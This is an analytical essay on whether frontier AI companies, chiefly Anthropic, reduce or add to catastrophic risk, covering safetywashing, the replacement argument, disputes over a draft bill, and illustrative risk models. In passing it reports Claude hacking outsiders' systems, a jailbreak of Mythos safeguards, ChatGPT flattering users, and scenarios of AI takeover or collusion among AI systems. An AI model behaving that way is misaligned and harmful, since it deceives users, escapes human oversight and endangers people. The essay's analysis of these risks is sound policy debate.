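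That was a fair inference when they made it, but it fits 2026 less well, because that year Anthropic lost federal business over its limits on military use and invited outside evaluators into its offices. One employee, who joined in 2021, says that many of the critics' facts are wrong and that they would have quit and spoken out years ago if the critics' picture were accurate. The employee wrote down in advance what would make them leave, including a severe or wilful breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Part of the employee's confidence comes from information that outsiders can't see and so can't use to decide whom to trust.

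The record undermines the idea that Anthropic is a different kind of company, whose word people can accept without checking. It doesn't show that Anthropic is worse than its rivals, and its harshest critics say the others are worse.

### A good reputation as a resource

A company can keep its promises and still do harm by looking safe. Building frontier AI takes money, talented staff and public tolerance, and a company with a reputation for safety can get all three more easily. If it then uses them to build more capable models, its safety work has contributed to the danger.

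Safety work could raise the overall risk of catastrophe even if the work is sound and the company is honest about it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence in the next decade, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. The overall risk is 10%. Better safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, but it also reassures investors and lawmakers, which raises the chance of superintelligence arriving in that decade to 60%. The overall risk is now 10.8%.

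Critics use the word "safetywashing" for a company's presenting itself as safer than it is in order to gain trust or avoid regulation. The company may make a false claim or, more subtly, a true claim about a minor danger that reassures people about a major one. For example, training a chatbot to be polite and to refuse crude requests makes it safer in a sense, and fit to sell, but does little to show that anyone could control a superintelligence. Liron Shapira, a critic of the AI companies, uses a related word, "tractability-washing", for giving the impression that safety research is keeping up when it isn't.

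Karpf sees this danger in the outside evaluators that Amodei offered to admit in September 2026. He argues that banks have on-site supervisors because the law requires them, and that such monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines. He also argues that an evaluator who sits among Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there, while one who earns as much as they do will depend on the company's backers. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Amodei has since written, in a November essay, that the evaluators have started work, and has proposed a law requiring them at every frontier company. Such a law would address Karpf's point about enforcement but do less about pay, and he also objects to letting the industry shape its own rules.

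Donors and investors have had to consider whether their support signals approval of a company. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for decades, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn, who did invest, has said that the signal gave him pause too. He defends his choice by arguing that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so his refusal would not have slowed Anthropic down, and that he spends the proceeds on AI safety. This is a good answer to the concern about money, but he is less sure about the signal. He allows that having investors who cared about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

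The same problem arises with careers advice. One critic complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as handpicked ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems, even though some were in IT support or ordinary software engineering. 80,000 Hours removed one of these listings.

Amodei, like Karnofsky, thinks that recruitment pushes rivals to become more careful. He writes in his November essay that he asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A critic can accept this and still observe that talented people who worry about AI are going to work on building it. The two sides agree that Anthropic's reputation attracts staff, but disagree about whether the resulting pressure on rivals outweighs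 the work those staff do on Anthropic's models.

A respected company can also use its reputation to alarm people. When Anthropic's safety staff said in September 2026 that AI might kill everyone, they were harder to dismiss than outside campaigners. The legitimacy argument is strongest against companies that reassure the public and weaker against one whose staff and prospectus warn of extinction. But a company that gives such warnings and keeps building AI may teach people not to take them seriously.

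### "Someone worse would do it"

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport responded to those warnings with a moral objection that does not depend on Anthropic's competence or honesty. He argues that its staff are building something they believe might kill everyone, and that the people they are putting at risk have not agreed to it.

The usual defence is that a less careful company would build the same thing. This argument has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that the danger will exist anyway, so one more company adds little to it. People don't accept this excuse elsewhere. A laboratory with a 1% chance each month of releasing a deadly virus can't justify itself by pointing to another laboratory that is just as careless.

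Arithmetic gives little support to the excuse that a catastrophe "would happen anyway" if one company withdrew. Suppose three companies each have an 80% chance of building superintelligence, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of losing control of it. The chance of catastrophe is about 89%, and one company's withdrawal lowers it only to 86% because disaster was so likely to begin with. Suppose instead that each company has a separate 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total is about 3%, and a company that withdraws removes a third of it. The excuse is truest when catastrophe is already very likely, or when the companies' methods are so alike that they would all fail together.

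The strong version of the argument for supporting a careful company, which Amodei holds, is that such a company reduces the danger. He rejects the idea that AI is a gamble with fixed odds, and says that Anthropic's choices reduce the risk from the whole industry. If he is right, a careful company that withdrew to avoid complicity would leave everyone in more danger.

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Anyone who counts only consequences must tell George to accept. Williams objected that people are responsible for what they do in a way that they are not responsible for what others do. On this view, George may refuse even if his refusal means that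 somebody makes slightly more weapons.

Amodei has a further reply that George did not have, because AI could also do enormous good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and he argues that not building AI would deprive people of such cures or leave the technology to authoritarian states. Societies do impose risks on people without asking each of them, as with traffic and power stations, when the benefits are large and widely shared. But they usually insist that the risk be small and that someone other than the owner decide whether it is worth taking. Amodei's own estimate of the risk, 10% to 25%, is not small. A company cannot meet the second condition alone, though a democratic government could.

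Any AI company can also make the replacement argument, that a worse company would take its place if it stopped. Each founder can believe that the others are worse, and several seem to have started companies for that reason. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google with the technology, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Both groups wanted the technology to be developed more responsibly, but each added another competitor by starting a company.

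These arguments don't settle what an outsider should do. Someone who agrees with Williams has a reason not to build these systems or invest in them, even if staying out makes matters slightly worse. They have much less reason to ignore a company's published safety research, or to stay neutral when a government tries to punish the company for refusing to help with mass surveillance.

### When no plan is good enough

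Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied AI risk since long before the present AI companies existed, think the differences between those companies hardly matter. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that present training methods would produce a superintelligence whose goals nobody chose, and that it would kill everyone in pursuing them. On this view, even the safest company falls far short of the standard that would keep people alive.

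*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, a supplement to the book, advises governments not to adopt any plan that needs the companies' consent. It calls for a halt to the race to superintelligence in every country at once. It recommends consulting people who understand chips, data centres and the monitoring of foreign powers, because skill at making AI more capable does not qualify someone to decide whether to stop. If a government must deal with one of the companies' leaders, it suggests Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, because he is the only one who, by its account, has consistently kept his word. It stresses that this advice is given with little confidence and meant only as a comparison.

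Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Karnofsky that one company quitting would not remove the danger. They write that if OpenAI shut down tomorrow, some other company or country would destroy the world instead, and that if Altman tried to shut it down, his own company and Microsoft would probably stop him. Karnofsky concludes that a careful company should stay in the race, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it makes little difference what any one company does and that people should put their effort into governments.

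Anthropic's own staff concede part of this case. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, admitted that the company still doesn't know how it would align a superintelligence and may not be heading towards an answer, though he believes it is trying its best. Amodei is more hopeful. In September he argued that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. In November he wrote that safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

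The disagreement is about whether lessons from today's models will still hold for systems much more capable than people. If they will, a company that studies its models carefully makes everyone safer, but otherwise its findings are mostly about a different problem. No experiment on current models can settle this completely, because the doubt is about future models that are unlike them. Technical pessimism leads to indifference between companies only when it is extreme. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if a careful company leads and 70% if a careless one does is very pessimistic but still has good reason to care which of them leads.

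### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon took a less extreme position than Yudkowsky and Soares when he left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing straight to self-improving superintelligence, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, and that he was leaving the industry altogether. He did not call the safety work fake. CTech reports that he thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

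He was in some ways a limited witness, since he was 27 and had spent three years working on the training that makes models capable, not on safety. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that it would in the future, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also described an atmosphere in which fear of OpenAI and China, sometimes excessive, helped to justify pressing on. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

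Other people confirmed one of Coxon's claims, about what insiders believe. Hubinger wrote that he was correct, and Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. The software blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But their remedies differ. Coxon was prepared to consider a ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote in an essay the same week that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The blogger concludes that the two men never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in control.

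### The proposal to shut down

Some critics think a frontier company should do what Coxon did. It would close, and say it was doing so because AI could end the human race, nobody knew how to make it safe, and it did not want to be responsible. They hope to influence governments, which would find it hard to ignore a company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars because it feared its own product. They don't expect the other companies to follow at once, but a closure might also persuade rivals who say they would like to slow down that somebody else is willing to go first.

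A milder version would keep the company open but have it stop building more capable models. It would spend its whole budget on safety research and on helping countries and companies agree to slow down, until the money ran out. This answers the objection that a company that has shut down can do no safety research, because its staff could study the models they already had and try to negotiate access to newer ones elsewhere. Advocates of this plan accept that it would probably fail to stop the race. They think the present approach, racing while doing some safety research on the side, is even less likely to work.

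Karnofsky worries that a company that stops on unclear evidence will seem to be raising a false alarm, and this concern applies to both versions. Outsiders might also see the announcement as an excuse. If a smaller company that was losing money said its product was too dangerous to sell, many people would assume that the AI bubble was bursting. Only a leading company could hope to be believed, and it would give up the most by stopping.

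Coxon's resignation hints at the size of the effect. Coxon, a young researcher, gave up four months' worth of unvested shares, and within a week a senator had promised a bill to pause AI development and the heads of four companies had endorsed a slower pace. His resignation wasn't the only cause. Senator Bernie Sanders already favoured a pause, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter on slowing down in July, and the break-in at Hugging Face had frightened people that summer. Still, the public paid attention to someone who gave something up, and a company has far more to give up than he did. It is less clear that this attention would lead to a law before rivals had hired the company's staff.

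Investors could object to a shutdown. Anthropic, like OpenAI's commercial arm, is a public benefit corporation, and advocates of a shutdown think this would make it lawful. But the benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good, so building AI is part of the company's purpose. Directors who wanted to stop would have to argue that developing AI responsibly now meant not developing it at all. Amodei said in November that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in safe AI. Well before then, critics had asked the company what evidence would lead it to stop and who would decide, and they said they had found no answer.

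## The case for judging companies act by act and pressing for law

Advocates can press for laws without waiting for an AI company to shut down or prove its good faith. Some people who follow the industry closely therefore neither support nor oppose Anthropic as a whole. They judge each act by the same standard, whichever company is responsible, and want law to restrain companies that don't respond to praise or criticism.

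The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) comes close to this position in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He credits the company with taking bold stands, some at substantial sacrifice, and considers its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He finds some of its other actions deeply disappointing.

### Competition and a legal minimum

People in this camp accept part of Amodei's theory of a race to the top, because competition does push companies to fix faults that customers notice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users to an absurd degree. Users complained, the chief executive promised fixes, and the company withdrew the update within days. When one company fixes a fault like this, its rivals have to fix it too or lose business.

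The worst dangers, however, fall mostly on people who aren't customers. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will be satisfied with a model that provides it, and needs only one capable model without filters. To prevent such a disaster, every company whose models could cause it has to take good enough precautions. Competition makes some companies safer, but it can't guarantee that all of them will be safe enough, or soon enough. Meta, for example, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published its own.

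The remedy is to pair competition with a legal minimum. A careful company can find out which precautions are practical and what they cost, so lawmakers don't have to guess what to require. Lawmakers can then require those precautions of everyone, including the most reckless company, which could otherwise ignore them, so that the careful company stops losing business to less careful rivals.

Amodei agrees with much of this. In his November essay, he accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that a leading company speeds up the whole field even as it pulls its rivals towards better practices. He asks for a law that would require risk assessments and outside evaluators, and limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. His critics in the middle camp also want a binding law, but they doubt that Anthropic can be relied on before such a law exists, or that it will use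 its influence to get a good one.

### The exchange between Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei

That doubt became a public argument in October 2026, after *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft but said the company would revise parts of it. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that this response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei replied at length two days later. His post drew more than 800,000 views within hours, according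 to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

Four of Calvin's nine points were about how hard Anthropic is working to build more powerful AI. The company has a team designing its own chips and has made deals for $500 billion of computing power. Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, and the company spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research. Amodei didn't deny any of this, but he called it ordinary business and pointed out that it came before his September call for a slower pace.

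The other five points were about safety and policy.

- Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause by itself from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is public, and GovAI confirms the change. Amodei defended it as necessary flexibility.
- Anthropic wrote a second, weaker document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin said contains no binding rules on models used inside the company. Anthropic published it to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, so anyone can compare the two documents. Amodei's defence was again flexibility.
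- After Claude had hacked into outsiders' systems, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back, which supports Calvin's complaint. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better.
- Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House announced an accord on superintelligence. Amodei made the same concession here.
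- The draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. The text is public, but the two sides read it differently. In Cimino's statement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces, he said that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency while guarding against abuse of the power. Amodei took responsibility for this episode too.

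Amodei's concessions are narrower than they appear. He regretted how the company had handled the remark about second place, but he wrote in the same reply that his strategy works far better for a company at the frontier, which is close to what the remark meant. In November he added that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

He also argued that Calvin had left out most of the record. He said Anthropic had made nine decisions over the same year that were good for safety and bad for business, and that these far outweighed Calvin's list.

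- Anthropic helped to pass SB 53 at a time when, Amodei said, supporting AI regulation was politically perilous. Its endorsement is on record. His further claim, that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, is harder to check. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a similar split over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.
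- Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against Claude. Users can see the refusals for themselves, and Mowshowitz calls the filtering "crazy aggressive". Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that it has blocked possible attempts to make such weapons.
- It had its powerful Mythos models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Outsiders could watch the staged release, but the February date comes from the company.
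- Amodei published an essay on AI policy in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) confirms that he asked for the government to have that power. Critics of the draft bill say it would have made the power very difficult to use.
- Anthropic refused the government's terms for military use of Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) confirms that the Pentagon blacklisted the company over this. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them*, agrees that clashing with the administration has been expensive.
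- It supported limits on exports of advanced chips, which Mowshowitz says OpenAI has stopped supporting. Fortune (2025) records a hostile response from the chipmaker Nvidia, which accused Anthropic of lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the company they are supposed to restrain. The limits do hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so they aren't purely a sacrifice.
- It turned away companies under Chinese control. The public can't easily see which customers a company has refused, and Mack (2026), in *Live updates*, described Amodei that same day as under scrutiny for deals with China.
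- It published long reports on its models and their risks. Anyone can read them, and Mowshowitz notes that the evaluation group METR questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.
- It gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts this as a real cost. The gift says less about safety than the other decisions do, and the fund will be worth more if Anthropic grows faster.

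Mowshowitz shares many of Calvin's criticisms, but he agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a good deal and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. He thinks, though, that other legitimate considerations, including some the public couldn't see, forced the company to make several of them. A decision that Anthropic would have had to make anyway is weaker evidence of its character.

The two men agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much each one should count. Each list has nine entries, so counting them can't settle the disagreement.

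### Three tests for an act

An act deserves more weight if the company made a real sacrifice to do it, if outsiders can check it, and if it binds the company later. Sacrifice matters because a company that only wanted to look careful would choose something easier. Economists call this a costly signal. Checking matters because companies describe their own conduct generously. A binding act will still protect people after the company's leaders, or their incentives, have changed.

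Amodei says that Anthropic probably gave up a "significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying Mythos. That would be expensive in this industry. By October, Anthropic itself said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. But announcing that a model is too dangerous to release is also good advertising, and Masnick (2026) placed the announcement somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution. The delay probably cost Anthropic money, but less than the full value of the lost months.

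Outsiders saw Anthropic limit Mythos to selected organisations that could use it to repair their software, and then offer the public a version called Fable 5 with extra guardrails. But they could not see what the company knew in February or why it waited. Soon after the June release, Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, told the government about a jailbreak, which called the safeguards into question. The Trump administration put export controls on the models, and Anthropic shut off access. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that two weeks later the commerce secretary decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and let companies and agencies use Mythos again. The administration was already quarrelling with Anthropic, so its alarm isn't a neutral judgment of the safeguards. Still, the episode shows that anyone can learn only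 a little about a safeguard from knowing that a company spent four months on it.

The delay did not bind Anthropic, which can release its next model as quickly as the law and its own policy allow. That policy is now less strict. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

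By contrast, how much Anthropic risked or lost by supporting SB 53 is open to dispute. Amodei stresses the political danger, but Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that regulation is good for Anthropic's business, because the company can't afford for the industry to stop being an oligopoly unless its own revenue keeps growing at a radical pace. This explanation doesn't fit SB 53 especially well, because the law exempts smaller companies from some of its burdens, and a company trying to keep newcomers out would want the opposite. Still, nobody has shown that the endorsement lost Anthropic much money.

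Outsiders can read both the endorsement and the law, though they can't see everything Anthropic said in private while legislators were negotiating. Unlike the Mythos delay, SB 53 applies to Anthropic and its large rivals alike, and none of them can withdraw from it. Anthropic may have risked less by supporting the law than by delaying Mythos, but the support could do more lasting good, which a person who judged acts only by the sacrifice involved would miss.

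The same tests help in judging failures. The remark about second place was unwise, but it didn't commit anyone to anything. The draft bill would have bound every company and state if Congress had passed it, and Hashim feared that it could block stronger regulation for years. So the bill deserved far more of the critics' anger than the remark, even though Amodei's apology covered both.

### The objection from supporters

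People who want to encourage the better companies worry that this method punishes candour. Anthropic publishes long risk reports, and its chief executive answers critics by name, which gives critics more material than they get from a company that publishes little. The company that responds to criticism would then suffer most from it, much as Scott Alexander warned in 2022.

This point has some merit, and it should change how critics compare companies. A missing report ought to count against a company at least as heavily as a flawed one. When critics attack Anthropic's draft bill, they should also ask which bills OpenAI, Google and Meta are supporting. Critics who apply the tests only to Anthropic, because it is the only company likely to reply, are not holding all the companies to the same standard.

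Softer criticism of Anthropic would be a poor remedy, and Amodei doesn't ask for it. He told Calvin that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day". Criticism of the draft bill also had an effect. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised to rewrite the bill four days after it leaked. Mowshowitz thought the changes Cimino described were too small, but they don't seem to have helped any worse company.

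A campaign that persuades only Anthropic to accept a burden may leave it at a disadvantage to its rivals. Pressing for law avoids much of this problem because a statute can put the same burden on every large developer, at least within the country that passes it.

### The objection from opponents

Opponents of all the companies make the reverse complaint, that someone who judges each act separately can approve of one after another without noticing where the company is going. For example, an arms manufacturer might have an excellent record on factory accidents while its weapons do great harm.

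In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) says he isn't sure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has a greater one, to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". By that standard, nine costly decisions in a year may be far too few, because they should be compared with everything the company could have done. Soares complains that Amodei falls short even in what he says. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei began talking about whether Jacob Coxon's criticism had been aimed mainly at Anthropic.

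In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous CA23 credits some of Anthropic's acts but rejects its overall plan. CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. But CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, the plan could fail even if every safety measure along the way was worthwhile, because Anthropic would have almost no time for the research that the race was supposed to make possible.

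Defenders of the act-by-act method can answer that building AI is itself one of the acts to judge. Calvin included it in his first four points, which were about chips, computing power and automated research, but Amodei set those points aside as ordinary business. An opponent would say that this business is the main thing to judge. Anyone who uses the method honestly has to include it, and may well find that $500 billion of computing power outweighs a delayed release.

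People can also act without reaching a verdict on the whole company. Calvin can welcome Anthropic's support for one law and fight its draft of another without deciding whether the company should exist. The method is less useful to people who have to judge the company as a whole, such as an engineer considering a job on Claude's next model. It also offers little to people who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares. They would consider a legal minimum too low if it still allowed companies to build superintelligence, and would judge each act mainly by whether it brought a ban closer.

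## Whether partial safety lowers the total risk

Crediting a company for a single precaution makes sense only if the precaution helps even while the company remains unsafe. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that some people think a partial victory in AI is worth nothing, and that he had never seen a reason to find any of their arguments even 50% likely. Whether he is right depends on how the risks from different companies combine. One company's care does little if a single careless rival is enough to cause a catastrophe, but if the first company to build superintelligence determines everyone's future, it matters a great deal which company is first.

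To see the difference, suppose three companies have a 5%, 10% and 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. These numbers, and all the others in the models below, are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

### If one failure anywhere is enough

Suppose three companies have independent risks of 5%, 10% and 20% of causing a catastrophe for everyone. The chance that all three avoid causing one is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 68.4%, so the total risk is 31.6%. In general, if the companies' risks are p1, p2 and p3, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3).

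If the most careful company halved its risk, from 5% to 2.5%, the total would fall only to 29.8%. Even if that company became perfectly safe, the total would still be 28%, because most of the risk comes from its rivals. Halving the most reckless company's risk instead would lower the total to about 23%.

If the rivals copy some of the careful company's precautions and cut their own risks to 8% and 16%, while the careful company stays at 2.5%, the total risk falls to 24.7%. Most of that reduction comes from the rivals, although neither has become as safe as the careful company was to begin with. This is why Karnofsky cares so much about making precautions easy enough for others to adopt.

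In the same model, a new company adds to the total risk even if it is careful. With only the two rivals, the total risk is 28%. Adding a third company with a risk of 5% raises it to 31.6%. To bring the total back to 28%, the new company has to get both rivals to cut their risks by about a seventh.

The formula is correct only if the companies' failures are independent, and they probably aren't. The companies train their models in similar ways, so a flaw that causes one to fail might cause them all to fail. In the extreme case, where any flaw that would cause one company to fail would also cause every less careful company to fail, the total risk is the most reckless company's 20%. The careful company's precautions then don't lower the total unless another company copies them. But companies that share a flaw can also share the remedy, so a discovery at one could help all three.

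### If the first company decides the outcome

Suppose instead that one company is the first to build a system so capable that it determines what happens next. Either the system escapes control, or it works as intended and stops any other system from doing harm. Only the winner's risk matters, so the total is the average of the three companies' risks, weighted by each company's chance of being first. If those chances are equal, the total is 11.7%, which is lower than before because only one company ever takes the risk.

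Under this model, people have a reason to want the careful company to win. If its chance of being first rises to one half, and each rival's falls to one quarter, the total risk falls to 10%. But this gain is easy to lose. If the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises each company's risk by a sixth, the total goes back up to 11.7%. For the careful company, that is an increase from 5% to about 5.8%, which is too small for anyone to measure.

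The table compares the two models. In the right-hand column, every company in the field has an equal chance of being first.

| Situation | Total risk if one failure is enough | Total risk if the first company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two less careful companies (10% and 20%) | 28.0% | 15.0% |
| The careful company (5%) joins them | 31.6% | 11.7% |
| The careful company then halves its own risk | 29.8% | 10.8% |
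| Its rivals also improve, to 8% and 16% | 24.7% | 8.8% |

Better precautions lower the total risk in both columns. But the careful company's arrival raises the total in one column and lowers it in the other, even though the numbers are the same. Two people could therefore agree about how careful Anthropic and its rivals are and still disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

Bioterrorism is close to the case where one failure is enough for disaster, since an attacker can choose the least guarded AI model. An AI takeover might fit the other case, where the outcome depends on the company that finishes first, but only if that company gets far enough ahead to stop its rivals and then does so. If a careful company finishes three weeks early and two competitors then switch on their own systems, the danger from those systems would remain unless the careful company's systems could contain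 it.

### Whether the careful side could contain the rest

Karnofsky expects that partly safe companies could lower the total risk. He described to 80,000 Hours a world in which the three most successful companies take some precautions, perhaps far fewer than he would want. A second group, some way behind, takes fewer still, and some irresponsible parties take none. The leaders' AI systems would run most of the economy, and they would also look for dangerous AI systems and sabotage their illegal activities.

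The opposing worry is that attack may be much easier than defence. Even if 90% of the world's resources were on the good side, 1% might be enough to destroy it. Karnofsky replies that history contains very few cases like this. Criminals ignore rules that bind the police, yet most countries have kept a reasonable degree of law and order. His starting assumption is that the side with more resources will probably win.

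If Karnofsky is right, the first model overstates the risk of adding a careful company. Suppose the careful company's systems stop three quarters of the catastrophes that its rivals would otherwise cause. The rivals' risks then fall from 10% and 20% to 2.5% and 5%, and the total, including the careful company's own 5%, is about 12%, compared with 28% if it had stayed out. Stopping about one in seven of the rivals' catastrophes would be enough to offset the risk it adds. So defence doesn't have to be nearly perfect to justify having a careful company in the field, though it would have to be very good before anyone could call the result safe.

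Karnofsky's appeal to history is weaker than it looks. If a small group had ever destroyed civilisation, nobody would be here to cite the example, so we can infer less from the lack of examples than we could for an ordinary kind of accident. Until recently, small groups also had few weapons that could do damage on that scale. He grants that biological weapons could in theory be an exception, but points out that this has not happened yet.

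Wiblin thought engineered pandemics were the strongest case against his view. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives some reasons to agree. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that attracted more than 10,000 recruits, tried to bring about the end of the world in the 1990s. Police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, by one historian's account, but its attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen worries that AI could supply the competence such groups have lacked. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining a freely available model to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. A leading company's refusals do not affect a model that somebody has already downloaded and altered.

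The best defences against a pandemic may come from outside the AI companies. Governments can control the machines that make genetic material, require suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and use the police and intelligence services against people who want to cause mass death. Nielsen considers this the best reply to his argument. He expects these measures to work for a while, but doubts that they will keep working if AI improves faster than institutions can adapt. Wiblin was a little more hopeful because he had come across plausible ideas for giving defenders the advantage in biology.

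A reckless company could also defeat the better-resourced side if its AI began to improve itself very quickly and overtook everyone else before they could respond. Karnofsky answered that the same thing could happen at a careful company first, in which case any rogue system that came later would be behind and outnumbered. But his argument depends on the reckless companies trailing the careful ones, and he told Wiblin that if they aren't, "then we do have a problem". He also agreed that there might be situations where recklessness is an advantage. Wiblin's example was a government that hands military power to AI before it is comfortable doing so, because it fears that a rival will do it first. It might buy the AI from a company with poor safety practices because it felt it had no time to wait for a better one.

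Yudkowsky has a more basic objection. Karnofsky assumes that most AI systems will be on humanity's side, and Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone knows how to put them there. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he argues that superintelligent systems with their own goals would not keep one another in check out of respect for human law. They would do better by bargaining among themselves, and would have no reason to include us. Karnofsky agrees in part, saying that people would be in a great deal of trouble if almost all AI systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons. So the dispute about attack and defence depends partly on how likely a careful company is to produce an AI that really is on our side.

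### If safety works only past a threshold

In both models so far, a company can reduce its own risk a little at a time. Some people think real companies can't. They think the chance of success follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve as the amount of good safety work increases. At first the chance is just above zero, and a great deal of extra work barely raises it. It then climbs steeply before leveling off close to certainty.

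The application to safety comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote for MIRI in 2017. An investor asks a security expert to help a start-up that is building drones to buy and sell goods. The head of the start-up sees little need to worry about security, but the investor hopes that a few tips might raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. The expert replies that improvements multiply the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1 and tactful advice improves them fivefold, they are still 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%.

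The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a better project's chance of success far more, from 15% to 47%, or from 50% to 83%. The expert in the dialogue agrees that it would make sense to look for improvements if the chance were already around 15%. So a person who accepts the curve can still value partial safety, as long as they don't think AI companies are stuck at its far left, where success is very unlikely.

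Yudkowsky does think so, for reasons that together produce a curve of this shape. One reason is that many things have to go right at once. If success requires ten separate safeguards to work, and each has a 50% chance, the chance that all ten work is about 0.1%. Raising one of them from 50% to 90% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. But if the other nine were each 95% reliable, the same improvement would raise the chance of success from 32% to 57%. Wiblin described the pessimists' view similarly, imagining that survival might require a hundred measures, of which the world is taking perhaps half.

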